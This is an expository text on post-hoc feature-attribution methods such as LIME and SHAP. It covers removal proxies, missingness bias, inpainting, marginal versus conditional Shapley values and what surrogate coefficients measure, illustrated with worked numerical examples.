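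Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that, like SHAP, is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its columns, each column gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. If the family of possible models is rich enough, as it is for reasonably large neural networks, any score for a column can occur with any behaviour of the model as that column varies within a chosen range around $x$. This is possible because the model's outputs further from $x$ can be adjusted to produce the score without changing its behaviour within that range.

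A score alone therefore can't guarantee a better-than-random guess about whether raising a value would raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst case, but when Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real datasets, SHAP still came close to random guessing. LIME and simple gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. For a specific question, such as whether a higher income would help, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the income and querying the model directly.

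LIME's mapping for tables can reach almost any combination of values within the range of the data, but it loses information by merging values. Sokol and Flach illustrate this with a table of two numerical columns, whose bins divide the plane into rectangular cells. The instance is in the second cell of the top row. The model predicts the red class in the first cell of that row and the green class in the third and fourth. All three cells get the presence vector (0, 1), because they are outside the instance's bin for the first column and inside its bin for the second. The presence vector therefore discards the boundary between red and green, even though the bins in this example follow the model's predictions.

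A presence vector loses information in two ways. Dividing a column into bins gives up precision for simplicity, and readers can see this loss in a label such as "sugar between 40 and 80 g". Turning the bins into ones and zeros then merges all the bins except the instance's own, which is much harder to notice. This merging happens whenever a column has more than two bins or categories. With ten columns of four bins each, there are 1,048,576 combinations of bins but only 1,024 presence vectors. The instance's own combination has a vector to itself, while 59,049 combinations share the vector of all zeros.

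Merging can make an important column look irrelevant. Take the food product with 70 g of sugar, where the cut points are 40 and 80, and suppose a model of healthiness gives these outputs:

| Sugar | Unit | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 g | 0 | 0.9 |
| 40 g up to 80 g | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80 g or above | 0 | 0.1 |

LIME draws from the two outer bins equally often, so the average output is 0.5 whether the unit is on or off. LIME therefore gives sugar a weight of zero, even though sugar can move the output from 0.1 to 0.9. The weight would still be zero if more sugar raised the output by the same amount instead of lowering it.

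Lundberg and Lee note that the all-ones vector may contain less information than $x$ and still map back to it exactly, because $h_x$ supplies the rest. Recovering $x$ is therefore no evidence that the units are well chosen. For example, if the whole photograph is a single unit, $h_x(1)$ could return the photograph and $h_x(0)$ a grey rectangle. This mapping recovers the photograph exactly, but it can only show how the model's output for the photograph differs from its output for a grey rectangle.

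### When losing detail does no harm

Leaving out detail also makes an explanation readable, so omission alone is not enough reason to object to a particular set of units.

The philosopher Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, describes when it is legitimate to replace many detailed causes with a few broader ones. Once the broader variables are fixed, any further change to the details that is consistent with them should leave the effect the same. He calls this *conditional irrelevance*. For presence vectors, the broader variables are the units, and the effect is the model's output. If $u(a)$ is the presence vector that the forward mapping assigns to an input $a$, the condition is

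$$u(a) = u(b) \;\Rightarrow\; f(a) = f(b).$$

Any two inputs with the same units on and off must get the same output. Most real models will satisfy this condition only approximately, and perhaps only for the kinds of inputs they receive in use.

The sugar model fails the condition because products with very little sugar and products with a lot of sugar are both encoded as 0 but get opposite outputs. A model that checked only whether sugar was between 40 and 80 g would satisfy it. Classifier B also fails because adding "Aisha" to the application halves the score, even though all seven original words are still there.

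Whether an omission matters therefore depends on the model, and nobody can tell from the units alone. Hill and colleagues also tested a classifier of film reviews, and its output barely changed when they rearranged the sentences. An explanation of that classifier loses little by leaving out sentence order, but in the hospital model the order could determine the prediction. Hill and colleagues moved only whole sentences in the film reviews, so their result doesn't show whether the order of words within a sentence matters.

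In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) considers when the simplifications in explanations of AI models are legitimate idealizations, like those in science, and when they are deceptive. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods are subject to "idealization failure" and suggests remedies.

A user can check whether an omitted detail matters by holding the units fixed and varying that detail, for example by rearranging a text, drawing new values within each bin or tinting a photograph. If the output barely changes, the explanation can safely leave out that detail for that instance. The check requires extra queries and covers only the variations that someone thinks to try.

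## What does the model see when a unit is switched off?

The model usually receives a substitute for the unit, called a *removal proxy*. Most models need a complete input, so an explainer that switches off a unit has to put something in its place, such as a black patch in a photograph or another applicant's income in a loan application. The proxy affects the explanation because a unit's score measures the difference between the original content and the proxy.

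Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a beach. If painting the sky black lowers this to 0.4 and painting it blue leaves it at 0.9, the sky scores 0.5 with the black proxy and zero with the blue one. Both scores correctly measure how the classifier responded.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, that work by removing parts of the input. Some insert zeros or blur a region, some draw replacement values from a dataset, and some train a separate model without the missing part. Covert and colleagues compare removal to how people look for causes by imagining the same situation without one factor.

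That comparison works only if the proxy removes the unit's information and changes nothing else. If some of the information remains, the unit looks less important than it is. If the proxy adds something new, it may produce an *off-distribution input*, which is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's response may have little to do with the missing unit.

### Covering image regions with colour

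Sokol and Flach tested how well different colours hide the contents of a photograph. They took square photographs from ImageNet, resized them to 256 by 256 pixels and gave them to Inception v3, a standard image classifier. A segmentation algorithm divided each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions. They then covered more and more regions, from none to all, and tried 100 random patterns at each step.

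Sokol and Flach compared eleven ways of colouring the covered regions. Six used a fixed colour (black, white, red, green, blue or pink), and one used the mean colour of each region, which is LIME's default. The other four used random colours, and differed in whether all the covered regions shared a colour and whether the colours changed from one pattern to the next. For each altered photograph, they recorded the squared change in the probability of the class the network originally ranked first. A small change meant the network could still recognize the picture.

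Filling each region with its mean colour hid the least, and its disadvantage grew as the regions became smaller. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a small region often has nearly the same colour throughout, and filling it with its mean hardly alters it. A photograph filled this way throughout becomes a coarse mosaic in which the subject may still be obvious. The other ten colourings differed little from each other. Giving each region its own random colour hid very slightly less than using a single colour, because the regions' outlines remained visible.

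One photograph of a dog shows how large the difference can be. Sokol and Flach divided it into 11 regions and covered all but one of them:

| Photograph | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Intact | 84% |
| Ten regions in their mean colours | 78% |
| Ten regions in random colours | 56% |
| Ten regions in black | 15% |

When the ten regions are covered with mean colour, uncovering them adds only 6 percentage points to the probability, compared with 69 when they are covered with black. The mean-colour mosaic still shows a dog, so a user of that explanation might wrongly conclude that a single region holds nearly all the evidence for one. Sokol and Flach doubt a famous LIME study of wolves and huskies for the same reason, since it used mean colour to hide snow.

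They advise against mean colour, but their test can't show that black is a good proxy. They interpret every change in the prediction as a sign that the patches hid information, but a prediction can also change because the patches themselves confuse the network. The fall from 84% to 15% could have either cause. A fixed colour may also favour some classes over others. For example, blue might suggest sky or water.

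### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the errors that a removal proxy introduces, which they call *missingness bias*. They compared two image classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the whole picture. ViT-S, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a set. The researchers removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each made up of 196 such squares.

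Blacking out random squares of an image shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, notably "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. A picture covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network was responding to the mask rather than to what remained of the flatworm.

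The network's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues first blacked out the squares that seemed least relevant. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Other colours caused much the same problem. Blurring the squares reduced it, but people could still roughly recognize many of the completely blurred pictures.

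This bias distorts the scores as well as the predictions. If black squares make a picture look like a crossword, uncovering a patch of empty background makes it look less like one and can raise the probability of "flatworm". A linear surrogate would then give the background a positive weight, even though it contains no evidence of a flatworm.

To test how much LIME depends on the colour, Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different colours, using 1,000 altered copies of the picture each time, and compared the highest-scoring squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. Two random selections of 20 squares out of 196 share about two squares. Sokol and Flach found almost no difference between fixed colours, but they averaged the change in the prediction over many photographs and patterns. Two colours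 can lower the prediction equally on average even when their explanations highlight different regions.

Jain and colleagues also blacked out the squares that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction changed. They did this with ResNet-50's own LIME explanation, with explanations made for two other networks, and with a random ranking. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation of ResNet-50 from a random one. This doesn't prove that LIME's ranking was worthless, because blacking out squares introduced the same bias into the test.

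Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the problem in medical models too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, they fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. The model correctly detected a tumour in an intact scan, but classified the same scan as "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Across the dataset, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided covering the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

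Following Jain and colleagues, they measure this drift by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero if the shares are the same. Suppose a model labels half of the intact scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy". The bias is then $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. A value of zero doesn't guarantee that masking is harmless. If masking instead swapped the label of every scan in this example, the shares would still be equal.

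### Models that can accept a gap

A vision transformer doesn't need a removal proxy. It cuts the picture into patches, labels each with its position, and can then process any number of them, so a program can drop the patches that are switched off. When Jain and colleagues did this, ViT-S usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the picture. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

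Dropping patches also makes LIME's explanation the same for every fill colour, but only because no fill colour is used, so the ranking test is better evidence. When the researchers dropped the patches that ViT-S's own explanation ranked highest, ViT-S's predictions changed faster than with the other three rankings, and the random ranking had little effect. Part of the improvement came from the type of network, because ViT-S was also less biased than ResNet-50 when both received black squares.

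In a more practical test, the researchers removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the networks still predicted. The transformer's list of objects changed less than the convolutional network's, which is desirable when an explainer is used to test whether a person's presence affects the prediction of another object, such as a bicycle.

Dropping patches requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't suit a true black box. Superpixels are also difficult to handle because their irregular edges cut across the square patches. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that a switched-off superpixel touched, which removed somewhat more of the picture than the presence vector specified.

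A model that accepts missing values may not treat them neutrally. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees and can take tables with missing values. On two medical datasets, leaving the values missing made the bias worse. A decision tree has to send a missing value down one of its branches, and any branch may favour a particular class.

Another remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of their squares blacked out at random. Its predictions became much more stable under masking, and its own LIME explanation now did better in the ranking test than the alternatives. But training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, and an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the one already in use.

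Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, MCal, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its outputs. If $s$ is the list of scores that the model gives the classes before converting them to probabilities, MCal replaces it with

$$R(s) = Ws + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of numbers and $b$ is a list of them. It chooses these numbers so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the intact one as often as possible. With two classes there are only six numbers to choose. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, a separate correction for each level of masking works better than a single one.

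This simple adjustment often reduced the bias more than retraining did. On the brain scans, it also improved LIME's and SHAP's results in a test of whether their top-ranked features are enough to preserve the model's confidence. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial.

That conclusion holds for their measure, but the correction can treat a reasonable answer as an error. If masking covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but MCal counts it as wrong because the intact scan showed a tumour. MCal works only with the class scores, so it can't restore the lost information, but it can shift the outputs towards what the model would have predicted anyway. The explanation then describes the model together with its correction, $R(f(h_x(z)))$. Fitting the correction also requires class scores for many intact and masked inputs, and some commercial language models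 don't provide these scores.

### Filling gaps with realistic content

Some researchers have tried to keep the altered pictures closer to real photographs. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) blurred the switched-off superpixels, added noise to them or changed their contrast. They judged the results by whether a picture and a distorted copy of it received similar explanations. With LIME's usual distance measure, the explanations were at least as similar as LIME's own when the alteration matched the distortion, such as blurring the superpixels of a blurred picture. A distance measure based on human vision made explanations more similar whichever alteration they used, and matching the distortion no longer gave an advantage.

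Similar explanations aren't necessarily correct, though, and these alterations remove little. If a 0 means that a dog's head is slightly blurred, the network may still recognize the head, and the head's score measures only how much its sharpness matters.

*Inpainting* replaces the region's contents with something plausible that another neural network generates from the surroundings. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) added an inpainting network called LaMa to LIME. One of their motivating examples was a photograph that Inception v3 classified as "band-aid". With LaMa, LIME ranked the plaster as the most important superpixel, which it didn't do with any of the eight rules they tried for choosing a fill colour.

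They compared their method with ordinary LIME and with an earlier version that used an older inpainting network, DeepFill:

| Fill | Distance from real photographs | Explanation score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.744 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

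The first column of numbers is the *Fréchet inception distance*, which compares the activations that real and altered pictures produce deep inside Inception v3, the network that Lindl and colleagues were explaining. Lower values mean that the altered pictures produce activations more like those of real ones. LaMa did far better than mean colour, but DeepFill did worse than it, so inpainting doesn't always bring the pictures closer to real ones.

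The explanation score comes from cropping the picture to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted regions and having the network classify the crop. The score falls as the crop gets smaller or the network's confidence rises, so lower is better. The table gives each inpainter's best average across several settings. The difference between mean colour and LaMa is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence. The gain is modest because the scores varied much more than that among the 100 test photographs.

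Inpainting works only if the surroundings don't reveal what was in the gap. In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the superpixels missed thin slivers at the edges of three rose hips. LaMa rebuilt the fruit from these slivers, so the rose hips were still in the picture after they were switched off. Extending the hidden area by eight pixels solved the problem, but it also removed part of any neighbouring superpixel, even one whose unit was on.

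Filling in a switched-off unit realistically can conflict with removing it. An inpainter that restored every missing object exactly would produce perfectly realistic pictures, but every unit would score zero.

A second assumption is that the inpainter can fill the gap with what belongs there. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and celebrities' faces, which may be a poor guide to a medical scan. If it fills a gap with something that affects the classifier's output, the missing unit's score includes the effect of the invented content.

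The content LaMa invents also depends on which other units are off. If an object spans two superpixels, LaMa may rebuild it when one is off and remove it only when both are. Lindl and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since neither half alone is then needed to show the object. They also suggest it as a reason their explanations varied more between runs than LIME's.

Even a perfect inpainter would lead to explanations that some users don't want. If the gap covers a dog's head and the body is still visible, the most plausible filling is another dog's head. The original head then gets little credit, even if the classifier relies on heads and not bodies.

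### Removing words

A text explainer can delete a word, replace it with a placeholder, or use a language model to suggest another word. For the phrase "a dull and tedious film", switching off "tedious" could give these results:

| Method | Text the model receives | What the score compares "tedious" with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "a dull and film" | No word |
| Placeholder | "a dull and UNKWORDZ film" | A meaningless string |
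| Substitute | "a dull and boring film", "a dull and lengthy film" | Words that are likely in this position |

Sokol and Flach consider text the easiest case because most text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so a word can actually be removed. But deletion can break the grammar, as it does here, and it shifts every later word to an earlier position. Sridhar and colleagues point out that a language model's representation of a word often depends on its position. Deletion can also produce a normal sentence with a different meaning, as when removing "not" turns "The film was not bad" into "The film was bad". The new sentence is in-distribution, but the model's response to it reflects the changed claim as well as the missing word.

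Replacing a switched-off word with a placeholder keeps the other words in their positions, but it adds an unfamiliar string unless the placeholder is a mask token used in the model's training.

Sridhar and colleagues tested a placeholder with Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions. Even after they fine-tuned the model on questions with missing words, its bias was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. Fine-tuning on masked brain scans had reduced the vision transformer's bias to 0.0007. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but removing words can clearly cause harm even though text can have gaps.

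With substitutes, the explainer can average the classifier's output over the words that a language model considers likely:

$$v(z) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{the remaining words})\, f(\text{text with } w \text{ in the gap}).$$

Suppose a film-review classifier gives "a dull and tedious film" a 0.05 probability of being positive. A language model replaces "tedious" with "boring" (probability 0.6), "lengthy" (0.3) or "beautiful" (0.1), and the classifier gives these versions 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The weighted average is 0.09, so "tedious" seems to lower the score by only 0.04. If the classifier gave "a dull and film" a score of 0.20, deleting "tedious" would instead give an estimated drop of 0.15.

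The substitutes make "tedious" look unimportant because "dull and" already suggests that another negative word will follow. The word adds little to what a reader could guess from the rest of the phrase, but the classifier may still respond strongly to it, so whether this is a flaw depends on which of these we want to measure.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

Researchers have debated this question most thoroughly for tabular data, where SHAP's definition and its usual approximation fill in missing values differently. The definition uses the *conditional* rule, which draws a missing value only from rows that match the values the explainer has kept, while the approximation uses the *marginal* rule, which draws it from the whole dataset. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that what Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation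 was the right definition.

A very small model is enough to show the disagreement. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores its second input. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are +1 or −1 with equal chance. The instance to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, for which the model's output is 1. The two rules give these masked-input functions:

| Presence vector | $v$ under the marginal rule | $v$ under the conditional rule |
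|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only in the third row, where the explainer keeps $x_2 = 1$ and hides $x_1$. The marginal rule draws $x_1$ as +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0. The conditional rule uses only rows in which $x_2$ is 1, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of those rows.

Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and $x_2$ never adds anything, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever unit comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each unit averages 1/2 over the two orders.

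#### The case for the marginal rule

Janzing and colleagues use almost the same example, with the values 0 and 1, and object to the conditional result because an input the model ignores should get no credit. They reach the marginal rule by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output, so one finds an input's effect by setting its value and observing the output.

This argument depends on a distinction between facts about a person and the numbers entered into a program. More education may lead to a higher income, but typing a different level of education into a form doesn't change the number in the income field. Setting one input is therefore no reason to change the distribution of the others, so the explainer should draw them as they occur in the data. In causal inference terms, the marginal rule describes an *intervention*, while the conditional rule describes an observation.

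The conditional rule can assign credit to an input that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, the marginal rule assigned it no credit, but the conditional rule assigned it some because it is correlated with the inputs that the model used.

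#### The case for the conditional rule

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the marginal rule combines values that never occur together. In the small example, half of the inputs it builds for the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have $x_1 \neq x_2$, which is impossible in the data. This is harmless when the model is $f = x_1$, but a complicated model may behave unpredictably on such inputs because its training did not determine how it should handle them.

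Consider three models that give the same output on every row of the data:

| Model | Scores under the marginal rule | Scores under the conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $1001x_1 - 1000x_2$ | 1001 and −1000 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Supporters of either rule could cite this table. A supporter of the marginal rule would say that the models are different functions and deserve different explanations. A supporter of the conditional rule would answer that the models differ only on inputs that never occur, and that scores of 1001 and −1000 don't help anyone understand an output of 1.

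The issue matters when auditing a model for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The original and fine-tuned versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and had similar conditional scores, but the marginal score for sex was zero in the fine-tuned version. An auditor who relied on the marginal score could conclude that the developers had removed the influence of sex, when the network had mostly replaced sex with other inputs that carry the same information.

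The auditor also can't use the conditional score to determine whether the model uses sex itself or something correlated with it, because the score can give credit to sex even when the model never receives it. The health data showed the same problem for body mass index. A rule that splits credit among correlated inputs may be better for detecting a possible problem than for identifying its source.

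Covert and colleagues make a more abstract case for the conditional rule. Suppose $f(x)$ is the probability of an outcome given everything known about a person. If we know only some of that information, the laws of probability require us to average $f$ over people who match on the known values. They argue that no other way of averaging over missing inputs is consistent with those laws. In the small example, if we know only that $x_2 = 1$, the output is certain to be 1, so the marginal rule's answer of 0 is a bad prediction.

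Frye and colleagues checked this interpretation with a survey of drug use. They trained a model to use people's answers about ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers. Scores calculated from the separate models' accuracy matched the original model's conditional scores. The conditional rule thus measures how much each answer helps to predict the outcome. Janzing and colleagues instead ask what would happen if someone changed an input. The laws of probability don't determine which of these questions an explanation should answer.

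#### Testing the two rules

The experiments on each side tend to assume the answer. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models, for which they took the correct score of input $i$ to be

$$\alpha_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the input's coefficient. The marginal rule came much closer to this value, but for a linear model this formula is exactly what the marginal rule calculates. Only sampling error could have made it miss.

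Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 columns each. In ordinary points, all the columns were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five columns were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five columns got the highest scores. The marginal rule's failure rate was a quarter with very little noise and two thirds with the most noise. The conditional rule failed far less often.

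In this experiment, the marginal rule caused errors by mixing values from different points. This broke the agreement between columns and created new outliers, so the model's outputs no longer showed which columns had made the original point unusual. But the test favours the conditional rule, because Frye and colleagues based the correct answer on how they had generated the data rather than on how the model calculated its result.

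Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. The marginal rule is "true to the model" and the conditional rule is "true to the data". They illustrate the difference with two linear models:

- *Loans.* They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked the inputs for each borrower, and set up to ten of them to their average values in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. A rejected applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which inputs the bank's model uses.
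- *Genes.* Using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, they simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of the genes. Their model tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it shared the credit with genes that the model had passed over.

The loan result again follows from the mathematics, since a linear model's marginal score for an input is how much the output changes when that input moves to its average. Real applicants also can't change one input at a time as freely as the test assumes. On the gene data, the marginal rule worked about as well as the conditional one when Chen and colleagues used a model that itself spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing to compute the conditional scores took six hours.

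The conditional rule is hard to apply because few rows match, so the explainer has to estimate how every group of inputs depends on every other, often with another machine-learning model. Errors in this estimate affect the scores, just as a bad inpainter affects the explanation of a photograph. The explainer avoids impossible inputs only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

The dispute continues. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that uses the marginal rule but allows only realistic combinations of values. In the small example, $x_1 = 1$ is realistic only with $x_2 = 1$, and vice versa. The compromise can't separate the contributions of inputs that always vary together, so it gives each input 1/2, the same as the conditional rule.

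The two rules agree when the inputs are independent, and Chen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to describe an input using independent factors. Changing the units can have a similar effect. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a single unit, that unit gets a score of 1 under both rules, and the explainer never has to build an impossible input. But the explanation no longer shows whether the model uses $x_1$ or $x_2$.

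## What do the surrogate's numbers measure?

A coefficient in a linear surrogate measures the average change in the model's output when a unit switches on. The explainer takes this average over many combinations of the other units, so the result depends on which combinations it samples and how it weights them.

The two-word review "not bad" is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a second classifier gives the same outputs as the one in the earlier table, except that it scores the full review 0.7 instead of 0.8. If all four presence vectors count equally and nothing penalises complexity, the best-fitting linear surrogate is

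$$g(z) = 0.325 + 0.25\,z_1 - 0.05\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ stands for "not" and $z_2$ for "bad".

| Text | Model's output $v(z)$ | Surrogate $g(z)$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.525 | +0.175 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.575 | −0.175 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| empty text | 0.5 | 0.325 | +0.175 |

The two texts that contain "not" have an average output of 0.55, and the two without it have an average of 0.30. The difference, 0.25, is the coefficient for "not". For "bad", the averages are 0.40 and 0.45, so the coefficient is −0.05.

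The coefficient of −0.05 for "bad" is the average of two larger changes in opposite directions. Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the output by 0.4, and adding it after "not" raises the output by 0.3. The small coefficient therefore doesn't mean that "bad" hardly matters.

The surrogate misses every output by 0.175. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that it reproduces, is only about 0.35. More samples can't improve the fit, because there are only four texts. An exact formula for the outputs needs one more term:

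$$v(z) = 0.5 - 0.1\,z_1 - 0.4\,z_2 + 0.7\,z_1 z_2.$$

The last term is an *interaction*, which is zero unless both words are present. A linear surrogate can't include this term, so least squares replaces $z_1 z_2$ with $\tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 - \tfrac14$, which is off by 1/4 on all four texts. Each word's coefficient therefore adds half of the interaction (0.35) to the word's own effect. The coefficient for "not" becomes 0.25 instead of −0.1, and the coefficient for "bad" becomes −0.05 instead of −0.4. A surrogate with interaction terms, or a decision tree, could match all four outputs.

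SHAP gives the two words the same coefficients, but its intercept is 0.5. This makes it exact for the full review and the empty text, but wrong by 0.35 for each word alone.

### The average with a unit on, minus the average with it off

For images, the calculation is the same with more units. LIME's image sampler flips a fair coin for each superpixel, so every combination of the other superpixels is equally likely whether superpixel $j$ is on or off. Their effects cancel in the comparison, and if all the sampled pictures count equally, the coefficient is

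$$a_j = \mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_j = 0].$$

Another way to write it is as an average over every set $S$ of other units:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S} \bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output with only the units in $S$ switched on. Covert and colleagues prove that these averages solve the unweighted least-squares problem. Game theorists know them as *Banzhaf values*, an alternative to Shapley values for measuring a player's influence. The intercept is the average output minus half the sum of the coefficients, so it generally differs from the output with everything off. In the "not bad" example it is 0.425 − 0.1, or 0.325, although the empty text scores 0.5.

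Garreau and Mardaoui arrived at the same formula by analysing LIME itself. They proved that if a model's outputs are bounded, LIME's coefficients for an image converge to fixed limits as the number of sampled pictures grows. The general formula for these limits is complicated because LIME uses a *kernel*, a function that gives more weight to pictures closer to the original. When the kernel is wide, all the pictures count almost equally, and the limit for each superpixel becomes the average output with that superpixel on minus the average with it off.

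The theorem guarantees that the coefficients converge, but it helps little in deciding how many pictures to sample. For 72 superpixels at the default kernel width, its bound is more than $10^{40}$ pictures, ignoring constants, whereas LIME draws 1,000 by default. The evidence that 1,000 can be enough comes from experiments on handwritten digits with very simple models, in which repeated runs gave coefficients close to the predicted limits.

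Garreau and Mardaoui also showed that the limit is *linear in $f$*. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each coefficient is the sum of the corresponding coefficients for the smaller models. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the explanations of its trees. Mardaoui and Garreau proved the same for text and confirmed it with two random forests, apart from some sampling noise. Linearity also means that a word gets a coefficient of zero if its presence raises the output of one part of a model and lowers that of another part equally.

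The coefficients are in the units of the output being explained, so they depend on which output the explainer uses. Many classifiers add up evidence as *log-odds* and then convert the total to a probability, and LIME normally explains the probability. Suppose each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds, starting from zero. A linear surrogate for the log-odds is exact, with coefficients of 2 and 2. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, because the second word is added when the probability is already close to 1. A surrogate for the probabilities gives each word 0.24 and misses every output by 0.07, because the conversion to probabilities creates an interaction between the words that is absent from the log-odds.

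Text needs a different formula because LIME's text sampler first picks how many words to remove. In a long document, any given word is present in about half of the samples. Among samples that contain a second given word, that share rises to two thirds, because those samples tend to have fewer deletions.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a complaint contains "refund" and 0 otherwise. The average output is about 2/3 when "the" is present and 1/3 when it is absent, so a simple comparison would credit "the" with 1/3. The regression avoids this mistake because it considers all the words together. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the limit for a wide kernel as

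$$a_j \approx 3\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_j = 1] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_k = 1]\Bigr).$$

The surrogate's coefficient for word $j$ is three times the difference between the average output when that word is present and the same average for a typical word. In a long complaint, "refund" gets 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and "the" gets 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0.

### Units that resemble their replacements

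If switching off a unit leaves the model's input almost the same, the output barely changes and the unit scores close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this can happen even when the unit is important for the prediction.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed number and adds up the results. If $\lambda_u$ is the multiplier for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is its original brightness and $\bar\xi_u$ is its brightness in the replacement image, superpixel $j$ gets the coefficient

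$$a_j = \sum_{u \in j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u).$$

Suppose a superpixel has two pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.7, and a linear model gives each a weight of 1. If black replaces both pixels, the superpixel's coefficient is 1.6. LIME's default replaces them with the superpixel's mean colour, which has a brightness of 0.8, so the coefficient is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. LIME would therefore give the sky a score of zero even if the model responded only to the sky's total brightness.

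Using black as the replacement color causes the opposite problem with dark regions. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, the multipliers were largest in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, but one superpixel there was already completely black, so its coefficient was zero, as the formula predicts.

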